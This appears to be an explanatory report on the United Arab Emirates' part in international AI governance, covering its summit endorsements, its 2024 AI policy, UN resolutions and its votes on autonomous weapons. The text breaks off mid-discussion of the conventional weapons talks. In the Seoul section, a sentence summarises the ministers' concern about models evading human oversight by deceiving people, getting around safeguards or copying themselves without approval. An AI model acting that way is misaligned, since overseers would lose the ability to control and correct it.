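# The United Arab Emirates in International AI Governance: AI Summits, the United Nations and Military AI

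## The UAE's international AI policy and what it signed at the AI summits

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has invested heavily in artificial intelligence and takes part in most of the international forums where governments discuss rules for it. The best known is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The UAE signed a declaration at all four. It is due to co-chair the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and to host the one after that. Its cabinet approved a written policy on how the UAE means to act in such forums in October 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits.

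### Who speaks for the UAE, and what an endorsement commits it to

Two government offices wrote the policy, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024). One is the office of Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. Cabral notes in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology* that many people regard him as the world's first AI minister. The other is the foreign ministry's office for advanced science and technology, which Omran Sharaf headed as assistant foreign minister when the cabinet approved the policy. Al Olama is the more visible of the two at the summits. He went to Bletchley Park, and he spoke for the government when it announced in New Delhi that it would host a summit itself. Sharaf said he expected the policy to raise trust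 among the country's strategic partners and to help Emirati companies and research institutions deal with AI's challenges internationally.

The summit declarations have no legal force. A government endorses one by adding its name to a list. Officials and journalists often say that states "signed" the declarations, but unlike a treaty signature, an endorsement is not followed by ratification, and no court can enforce the declaration.

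States have more ways to show where they stand at the United Nations than at the summits. Co-sponsoring a draft resolution, which means joining the group that formally proposes it, shows more support than voting for it. A state can also abstain, which records it as present but neither for nor against, or stay away and be recorded as not voting. When members adopt a text by consensus, they hold no vote, so the record shows only that nobody blocked it, and some members may have disliked it. The summits have no voting, so an endorsement there is a fairly weak signal, somewhere between joining a consensus and voting in favour.

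### The October 2024 policy

The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) is a few pages long and dated September 2024. Its stated purpose is to outline the principles that guide AI inside the country and to set guidelines for the UAE's position abroad. The government also wants the UAE to become a hub for AI innovation through international cooperation, to diversify the economy and improve the quality of life. Its online summary of the policy also lists strengthening the country's position as a global leader in AI as an objective. Much of the document is about national ambition, and its coverage of diplomacy is fairly thin.

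Six principles, whose initials spell ACCESS, take up most of the text:

- **Advancement** covers home-grown AI tools, research centres, computing clusters and money for start-ups. The government names the companies it has in mind, among them the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX.
- **Collaboration** covers joint research, exchanges of expertise and work with other countries on AI standards. The government also offers to build bridges between countries with different views.
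- **Community** is about equitable access to AI. The main international example is Falcon, a large language model that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released as open source.
- **Ethics** restates earlier national guidelines on fairness, accountability, privacy and similar values. The government announces eight principles here and then lists nine.
- **Sustainability** ties AI to the UN's development goals. On the electricity that data centres use, the UAE promises only to engage with the bodies that shape international standards.
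- **Safety** is the shortest of the six, at about a hundred words. The evidence offered is the UAE's membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support an initiative of the G7 countries on advanced AI, and its creation of a national Cybersecurity Council.

A separate list of five foreign-policy commitments bears most directly on the UAE's conduct. The UAE undertakes to engage actively in international AI forums. It will stress transparency and the "establishment of checkpoints within AI tools", which governments could use to make sure the tools comply with ethical standards. It supports international alliances for governing, securing and developing AI. It also supports international rules to hold nations accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". It will use AI and joint research responsibly to promote peace and stability.

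A commitment is worth testing only if some conduct would break it, and some of the five are easier to break than others. The UAE can satisfy the first by attending, and it attends nearly everything. The third requires little more, since almost any membership would count as support for an alliance. It is hard to think of anything that would clearly violate the fifth. The second is more specific than it looks, because a checkpoint that a government can use inside an AI product is a technical demand that readers can look for in the texts the UAE endorses. The Paris summit statement, the first after the policy, has a line on transparency but does not mention checkpoints, though Emirati diplomats may have asked for them. The fourth is the most useful test because UN records often show whether the UAE supported other states' proposals for international rules on harmful AI tools.

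The fourth commitment is broader in the foreign ministry's announcement than in the policy document. The policy is about tools that somebody *intends* to use for harm, such as AI that a state builds to attack a neighbour. The announcement is about tools that "could cause harm or destabilization", which would cover almost any powerful model, including those of Emirati developers. The announcement also refers to the "implementation" of regulations where the policy refers to the "development" of rules, and it promises five policies but lists six, two of them nearly identical. These differences seem more likely to come from loose editing or translation than from a second, bolder policy, so it is fairer to hold the UAE to the policy document's narrower wording.

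### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit was about frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. The governments warned that people might misuse such models on purpose, or that the models might fail to follow human intent, so that their makers lose control of them. They thought both problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI's power to amplify disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

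The governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, who should test and evaluate their systems and be open about how they monitor dangerous capabilities. The governments' own commitments were softer. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and develop policies based on risk, while accepting that approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. The only deadline they set was to meet again in 2024.

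The UK, as host, lists the UAE with 27 other countries and the European Union under the heading "countries represented". That heading does not strictly mean they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but a UK government press release names the UAE among the countries that did, and Duncan reported the same in *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* for the Emirati newspaper The National.

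Al Olama attended the Bletchley summit. Three weeks earlier, at a meeting on generative AI in Dubai, he had argued that governments must address the risks of AI now to prevent a "big catastrophe", according to *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023). This warning was close to the language of Bletchley, but his view of the remedy was different, at least in an on-stage interview with the CNN journalist Eleni Giokos. "You cannot govern AI," he told her, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*; governments could govern "the use cases" instead. He also wanted the world to agree on AI governance sooner than it had on climate change.

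The worry at Bletchley was about what a model can do before anyone puts it to a particular use. Governing the uses of AI, rather than the technology itself, does not necessarily address that worry. A government can thoroughly regulate AI in hospitals, banks and cars and still have no rule on whether a developer must test a new general-purpose model before releasing it.

### Three texts in Seoul, May 2024

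The Seoul summit produced three documents, each with a different list of names. The UAE is on one of the two government lists, and two Emirati organisations are on the company list.

Leaders met online on 21 May and agreed the Seoul Declaration. The UK ran the summit with South Korea, and the UK government's version, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), lists ten countries and the European Union, but not the UAE. This does not show that the UAE objected. According to its title, the declaration was made by participants in the leaders' session, and the UAE was one of seventeen countries, including India, Kenya and Switzerland, that joined the ministers' statement a day later without being on the leaders' list. Still, the UAE's name is not on the leaders' call for cooperation on AI to "protect and promote democratic values", or on the annex setting out their ambition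 for an international network on the science of AI safety. Both texts appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The UAE did endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the UAE with 26 other countries and the European Union. China took part in the summit but is not on the list. The statement is more specific about safety than the Bletchley or Paris texts. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

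The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit. A threshold here is the point at which the risk from a model would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce it. To find it, developers and governments have to define the dangerous capability and measure how far a model has it. The ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting credible external evaluation of models developed there. Many of the 27 countries have no frontier developer, so for them these provisions mostly concern models developed elsewhere, but two UAE organisations had identified themselves as frontier developers the day before.

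The Emirati organisations G42 and TII joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the AI Seoul Summit's document for companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists both among the sixteen original signatories, alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Both names also appear in the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

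Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework if it did not already have one. The framework must explain how the company will measure the risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by bad actors, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and what the company will do to stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish the thresholds before the Paris summit in early 2025. The UAE government was one of the states looking for common thresholds, and it could also have advised the two Emirati signatories on theirs.

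These commitments are all voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said regulation would obviously have to accompany them. The two Emirati signatories stressed different things. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Najwa Aaraj, the head of TII, put trust and safety at the core of the technology's development and said in the same statement that TII would keep its language models open source. Safety and open release can coexist, but open release makes the commitments harder to keep. A developer that discovers a danger can switch off a model running on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so it has to apply any threshold before release.

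### Paris, February 2025

The UAE signed the statement from the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists it among 58 countries, followed by the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same list. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, as DW (2025) reported.

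The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, innovation without too much market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better international coordination, as well as AI that is open, ethical and safe. They discussed AI's energy use for the first time at a summit and reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which they commend the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. It doesn't include the proposals on risk thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for this meeting. According to a footnote in the French version, the statement covers only civilian uses of AI, as the earlier summits did, so the UAE's endorsements at these summits are not evidence of its views on military AI.

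One concrete result of the Paris summit was a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Nine countries founded it, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, but not the UAE. The UAE's own large undertaking in Paris was a bilateral framework with France for cooperation on AI. President Emmanuel Macron and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the signing on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The French presidency announced that the UAE would invest in a data centre of up to one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at the heart of a new AI campus in France. It put the investment at 30 billion to 50 billion euros, according to *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune. *UAE French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), on the UAE president's official website,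 mohamedbinzayed.ae, is more cautious. It describes the framework as "targeting investment" in such a campus, which suggests a plan rather than a finished contract.

Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority and a member of the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology, signed for the UAE instead of Al Olama or Sharaf. Two French ministers signed for France. The agreement, worth far more than anything in the summit statement, therefore went through Abu Dhabi's leadership rather than the two federal offices that had written the international AI policy a few months before. What those offices publish doesn't cover all of the UAE's AI diplomacy.

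### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, published on 21 February 2026, a day later than expected. The UAE endorsed it, along with 85 other countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives a lower number in its headline, but it quotes the official total of 88 endorsements and also lists the UAE. The United States and China again endorsed the same text, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.

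The declaration is non-binding and its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) points out. Its seven pillars, or "chakras", include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, AI for science, and secure and trusted AI. The endorsing governments also promised cooperation that respects national sovereignty. A revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already set out these priorities. It opens with a Sanskrit principle that its drafters translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

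The more important news for the UAE that week was its role in future summits. It will co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva with Switzerland and host the 2028 summit, according to a report from the state news agency WAM in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) carried Al Olama's statement on the decision. Hosts have had a good deal of influence on these meetings. The British government made the first one about frontier risk, and the Indian government made the fourth about sharing benefits. A host has more influence than a state that only endorses a text it finds acceptable, because the host helps decide what the text is about.

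### How the texts changed, and whether the UAE changed with them

In 2023 the governments were concerned about catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In 2024 they tried to make that concern measurable by naming capabilities and planning thresholds. In 2025 they dropped the thresholds and gave priority to access, jobs and energy, and in 2026 security and trust were one of seven pillars. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 in 2023 to 86 in 2026. The texts may have become vaguer partly because more governments had to agree on them. The hosts' choice of subject probably mattered at least as much, since the United States and China both accepted the Bletchley text, with its warning of catastrophe.

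The UAE's own emphasis seems to have changed much less than that of the summits. Its policy dates from four months after Seoul, when the ministers' work on thresholds was supposed to be under way, but the pages on safety and foreign policy contain nothing on thresholds, the testing of frontier models or loss of human control. The government lists the international bodies in which it is active, including the Hiroshima group, a UN advisory body, a World Economic Forum alliance and meetings of the UN Security Council, but leaves out both Bletchley and Seoul. The policy deals at length with access, open models, sustainable development and the country's place as a hub for innovation. These themes are much closer to those of the later summits in Paris and New Delhi, which suggests that the summits moved towards the UAE's priorities.

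Al Olama's talk of a "big catastrophe" in October 2023 is the best evidence to the contrary, and it suggests that at least one senior official took the Bletchley agenda seriously. The government may also have seen frontier risk as a matter for G42 and TII, which had made their own commitments, and so left it out of a general statement of foreign policy. The Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 should give a better indication, because the UAE will share the chair. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out the Swiss government's two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second is broad enough for the two chairs to resume the unfinished work on thresholds if they want to.

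## UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the Global Dialogue on AI

In a little over two years, the United Nations went from a general resolution on civilian AI to a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. The UAE appears to have supported every step. The General Assembly took most of these decisions by consensus, so the best evidence of the UAE's support is the lists of co-sponsors and the statements of Emirati diplomats and ministers.

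### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The draft, the Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Much of it is about development. The Assembly resolves to narrow gaps in AI between and within countries and asks states to help poorer ones with training, technology and money.

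The passages on safety and rights are more demanding. The Assembly encourages states to promote measures for finding, testing and reducing risks during a system's design and before its deployment. It also wants users and outsiders to be able to report faults and misuse after deployment. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Most of the safety measures are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate", and the resolution is not binding.

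The UAE was the only Gulf monarchy among the 55 countries that co-sponsored the draft when it came out on 11 March, although others could still join before its adoption. Three days later, it joined the United States and others in publicly urging all UN members to co-sponsor the text (EEAS, *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024).

China led resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI or develop their own. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024. Lederer (2024) reported that the Assembly urged wealthy countries to close the widening gap with poorer ones. The UAE was not among the 28 original sponsors, which included Egypt, Iraq and Qatar. It became a sponsor later, along with more than a hundred other countries, according to the UN library's record of the UN General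 Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The final list of sponsors includes all six Gulf monarchies and the United States.

The UAE backed both resolutions, but it backed the American one earlier and more visibly. That difference is only modestly significant, because a state takes little political risk by joining a draft that most UN members already support, and the United States also supported the Chinese text, so states did not have to choose between the two. The content of the American draft is more significant. By co-sponsoring it, the UAE formally proposed that states encourage testing before deployment, a subject that its own October 2024 policy covers much less fully.

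### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

While diplomats worked on these resolutions, a group of experts advised the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on how to govern AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including academics, campaigners and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Al Olama was a member, and the co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika of Google. Al Olama seems to have been the only serving government minister in the group, which gave the UAE unusually senior representation. His individual contribution is hard to identify because the body made its recommendations collectively.

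Some of those recommendations fed into the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The last of its five objectives concerns AI. Governments promised to assess where the technology is heading, make their approaches to governing it compatible, and help developing countries build and govern AI systems. They also promised to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". To do this, they committed to creating an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. On financing, they only asked Guterres to develop options for voluntary funding, taking into account the advisory body's idea of a Global Fund on AI.

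The UAE set out its preferences before the negotiators had a first draft. Sarah AlAwadhi, a second secretary at the UAE Mission to the UN, aligned her country with statements by the Small States Group and by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. She supported efforts to "govern AI applications while promoting innovation in the development of AI" and asked for attention to people with disabilities, the use of AI against hate speech and disinformation, and 6G mobile networks.

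The word "applications" reflects the same distinction between the uses of AI and AI itself that Al Olama made in 2023. In the Compact, however, governments promise a responsible and accountable approach to the whole "life cycle" of new technologies, from before design through testing to decommissioning. Resolution 78/265 lists nearly the same stages. The UAE therefore accepted texts that cover earlier stages of development than its diplomats had asked for, though it conceded little because neither text is binding. The UAE got more of what it wanted on open-source AI, which AlAwadhi had also supported. The Compact commits governments to developing and maintaining open AI models, provided they are safe and secure.

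The UAE did not publicly complain about the result. Al Olama called the Compact "a vital roadmap for action" at a UN event in September 2024, and his government hosted an Arab consultation on it that year, according to the UAE Government's *Global Digital Compact* (2025).

### The Scientific Panel and the vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Neither body can make rules. The panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints for three years. They are to publish a yearly report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts up to two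 days and takes place alongside other UN events, under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its topics include human rights, human oversight, open models and the compatibility of national rules.

The UAE sent its foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, to the launch of the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. He argued that AI needs conditions that speed up innovation, "alongside guardrails to mitigate the risks", according to *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark launch* in the Emirati magazine Al Jundi. At the organisers' invitation, he also presented an Emirati project with Bhutan that uses AI in areas such as farming, health and public services. Bhutan's prime minister spoke alongside him.

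The Global Dialogue is easy to confuse with the similarly named "AI Governance Dialogue", held in Geneva in July 2025. Majed Al Mesmar, the head of the UAE's telecoms regulator, co-chaired the Geneva meeting with the French envoy Anne Bouverot (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). It was part of a summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and took place before the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Global Dialogue.

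When the General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, the United States objected to the new body and requested a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The UAE was not among those four states, but its vote is unconfirmed because the UN's press release does not name the 117, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The UAE most likely voted in favour, given that its foreign ministry welcomed the appointments four days later and one of the new members was Emirati.

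The UN General Assembly appointed Tuka Alhanai, an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) describes her as "one of two representatives from the Arab region" and credits her appointment partly to the country's investment in technology. "Representatives" is slightly misleading because the members serve in a personal capacity. Her seat brings the UAE prestige and probably a better understanding of the panel's work, but it does not give the Emirati government a say in the findings.

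On 19 June 2026, two members of the panel, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, briefed governments on its coming report. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities, the use of AI in humanitarian work, and the energy and water that data centres consume. The last question applies to the UAE itself, which is investing heavily in data centres. The UAE also had a diplomatic reason to ask it, because it was preparing to host a UN water conference with Senegal that December. Its diplomats listed three priorities for the Global Dialogue: AI for development, safety and responsible use, and the rights of women, children and people with disabilities.

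### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On the opening day, the Scientific Panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

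Al Olama spoke on behalf of the UAE's president. The fullest accounts of his speech come from the state news agency WAM, published in English in Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026) and at greater length in Arabic in Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026). He asked governments to move from regulating the technology to governing its "impact and outcomes", and to focus less on individual models and more on whole systems that bring together governments, important economic sectors and society. He argued that countries would succeed by building trust in how they use AI as well as by owning the most advanced models. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports him as saying that access to technology and infrastructure had to come first.

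His main example was the UAE's own government, which plans to bring AI agents into half of its operations within two years. An agent carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, such as checking an application, requesting a missing document and then issuing a decision. Al Olama presented the UAE as the first country to make such a commitment. He also described an AI system that helps officials draft laws faster. Afterwards he met Guterres and reaffirmed the UAE's support for the UN's work on AI.

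### What governing the effects of AI would require

The reports of the speech do not explain how a government would govern outcomes, but the UAE's plan for agents suggests a hypothetical case. If a ministry let an agent decide work permit applications, a regulator who cared only about effects would set a limit on wrongful refusals, check whether applicants of some nationalities fare worse than others, and require quick human review of disputed cases. If the agent exceeded the limit, the ministry would have to suspend it. None of these rules depends on which company made the underlying model or how it works.

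One advantage of this approach is that the rules stay valid when the ministry replaces one model with another, which now happens often. They also catch failures that tests of a model would miss, because a good model can make bad decisions if officials connect it to an outdated database. The many countries that use AI but have no developers to regulate can adopt them too.

They also require a lot of oversight. Somebody has to recheck a sample of the agent's decisions by hand, since otherwise nobody knows how many refusals were wrong. Applicants need a way to complain, and the reviewers must be independent of the ministry whose figures they are checking. That independence is harder to achieve when the government both operates the agents and writes the rules, as it would in the UAE. WAM's accounts mention no limits on harm and no reviewer. Al Olama did offer trust as a standard, but it is a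 poor substitute for either, because people can trust a system that treats them badly if they never see its error rate.

Even with all this in place, a regulator of outcomes can act only after they occur. That is workable for a wrongly refused permit, which an official can reverse, but not for an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. For irreversible harms like that, the only useful rules apply before release, so they have to be about the model.

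Agents also strengthen the case for such rules because a single flaw in a model can affect every ministry that builds its agents on it. Each ministry would see its own errors, but only the developer could properly fix the cause. One good test before release would take less work than dozens of separate investigations afterwards. The Assembly encouraged such testing in resolution 78/265, which the UAE co-sponsored, and the Scientific Panel's warning about safeguards makes it seem more urgent.

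Al Olama spoke of moving *from* regulating technology and *from* concentrating on models, which sounds more like a replacement than an addition. A more generous reading is that he asked only for a change of focus. That would conflict little with the resolution, since a government that studies a system's likely effects before deploying it is arguably governing impact already. But the UAE can't argue that models are only other countries' concern, since G42 and TII both develop them. Whether the government requires those two to test their models before release would be better evidence of its position than the speech.

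### The human-rights criticism

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed the statements that governments made in Geneva. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states promoting AI capacity-building also left out human rights, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments are divided on the subject. They also found very little on where states could work to keep AI from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, and the scholars thought the Dialogue could deliver on this.

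Al Olama's emphasis on access was therefore close to the meeting's central concern. The Group of 77's silence on human rights is weak evidence that the UAE opposes a human-rights approach, because a statement for such a large bloc contains only what all its members can accept. Uruguay, which delivered the bloc's statement (Group of 77, 2026), mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself. Human rights were also one of the Dialogue's official topics, and the co-chairs listed their protection among its recurring themes.

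The UAE's own statements are better evidence, and they are selective. In June its diplomats named the rights of women, children and people with disabilities, but did not mention privacy or a person's right to an explanation and a human review when an AI system makes a decision about them. Resolution 78/265 has language on all three omitted protections, which people would need most if AI agents ran half of a government's operations.

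## Military AI in UN votes, the conventional weapons talks and the REAIM summits

The summit declarations and UN texts on civilian AI leave out military uses, which governments discuss in separate forums. The UAE takes part in some of these forums, but less eagerly than in the civilian ones. It abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and voted for the next two. It does not appear to have explained the change, and it has said little about which rules it would accept.

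An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of those in use are defensive, according to Al Qubaisi (2025) in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, an essay for the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS. Some are as simple as a landmine, which needs only a trigger. Newer ones include drones and missiles in which a computer chooses the target instead of a soldier. A drone that flies itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense if a person must pick the target, though it may look identical to one that is. Governments still disagree about the definition after more than ten years of talks, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), which interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group.

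### The votes on autonomous weapons

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both abstained on the first resolution on the subject, which Austria led. Only the UAE has since changed its vote. The first two rows below cover the same resolution because the First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full General Assembly.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained | Abstained |
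| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 (78/241) | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 (79/62) | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 (80/57) | 164–6–7 | Yes | Abstained |

In 2023 the Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others on the problems that autonomous weapons raise, and to report by September 2024. It also put the subject on its agenda for the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In December 2024 it decided to hold informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members. The UAE voted yes, as did Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, the United Nations reported.

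The 2025 resolution went further by calling on the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, to work towards completing their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It did not ask them to start negotiating.

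The UAE voted for these resolutions but has been less active in promoting them. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of that year's resolution, lists 21 original sponsors, none of them an Arab state. By contrast, the UAE was an early co-sponsor of the American resolution on civilian AI and urged others to join it. For a further vote on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour but not how the UAE voted.

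### Why the UAE may have changed its vote

Before voting on the 2023 draft as a whole, the First Committee voted separately on eleven of its provisions. The UAE voted for all four operative paragraphs, which contain the draft's requests, and for a paragraph recognising Guterres's work on the subject, according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). But it still abstained on the whole draft. Saudi Arabia abstained on all of these votes. The UAE abstained again in the General Assembly seven weeks later, so its first abstention was presumably deliberate rather than a mistake.

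Among the other sceptical states, Russia argued that the draft would undermine the Geneva talks, and Iran complained that it left autonomous weapons undefined and brought in human rights. Human rights were probably not the UAE's concern, since the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) does not list it among the states that opposed or abstained on the relevant paragraph. Jordan spoke for the Arab Group after the vote, but only about small arms and ammunition.

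Changes in the texts probably do not explain why the UAE switched to voting yes, because the resolutions became more demanding between 2023 and 2025. The UAE was not following Saudi Arabia either, since the Saudis kept abstaining. Solidarity with them might explain the UAE's abstention in 2023, when the other four Gulf monarchies all voted in favour, but if so, something must have outweighed it a year later.

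Two explanations fit the timing better. The first is that in 2023 the Assembly was starting new work with an uncertain outcome, whereas by December 2024 that work had led to a report and a plan for more discussion, which a cautious government could easily accept. The second is that the UAE cabinet had approved its international AI policy in October 2024, promising to support international rules on AI tools intended to harm or destabilise nations. Abstaining again two months later would have looked awkward. However, the policy may have resulted from the same rethinking rather than caused it.

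The two yes votes are consistent with that promise, but they are a fairly easy test of it because neither resolution limits what a state may build, buy or sell.

### AI in the rest of the armed forces

Armies mostly use AI for purposes other than autonomous weapons, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and suggesting targets to an officer, and the Assembly deals with these uses in separate resolutions. On 1 December 2025 it voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain, where states can discuss its opportunities and risks, proposals for rules and possible next steps. Saudi Arabia abstained again. The UAE almost certainly voted yes, since it was not among the ten states that voted against or abstained, and it was present at the same meeting to vote for the autonomous weapons resolution.

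The UAE's vote on a third text is harder to infer. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, France and Britain, but not the UAE. The United Nations does not name the 44 states that abstained, and the UAE could be one of them. The UAE has no nuclear weapons, but many states without them have alliances or security ties with countries that do.

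### How one state can stop the talks in Geneva

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so governments that want binding rules have mostly pursued them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which the UAE is a party. The convention has separate protocols for particular types of weapon, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a protocol covering them.

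States in the conventional weapons talks decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a proposal that every other state supports. Often the others weaken the text in advance to avoid an objection. Human Rights Watch gives the consensus rule as the main reason the talks, which began in 2014, had produced nothing of substance by the end of 2023. The rule also makes the large military powers more willing to take part, and a treaty without them would bind few of the states that build the most advanced weapons.

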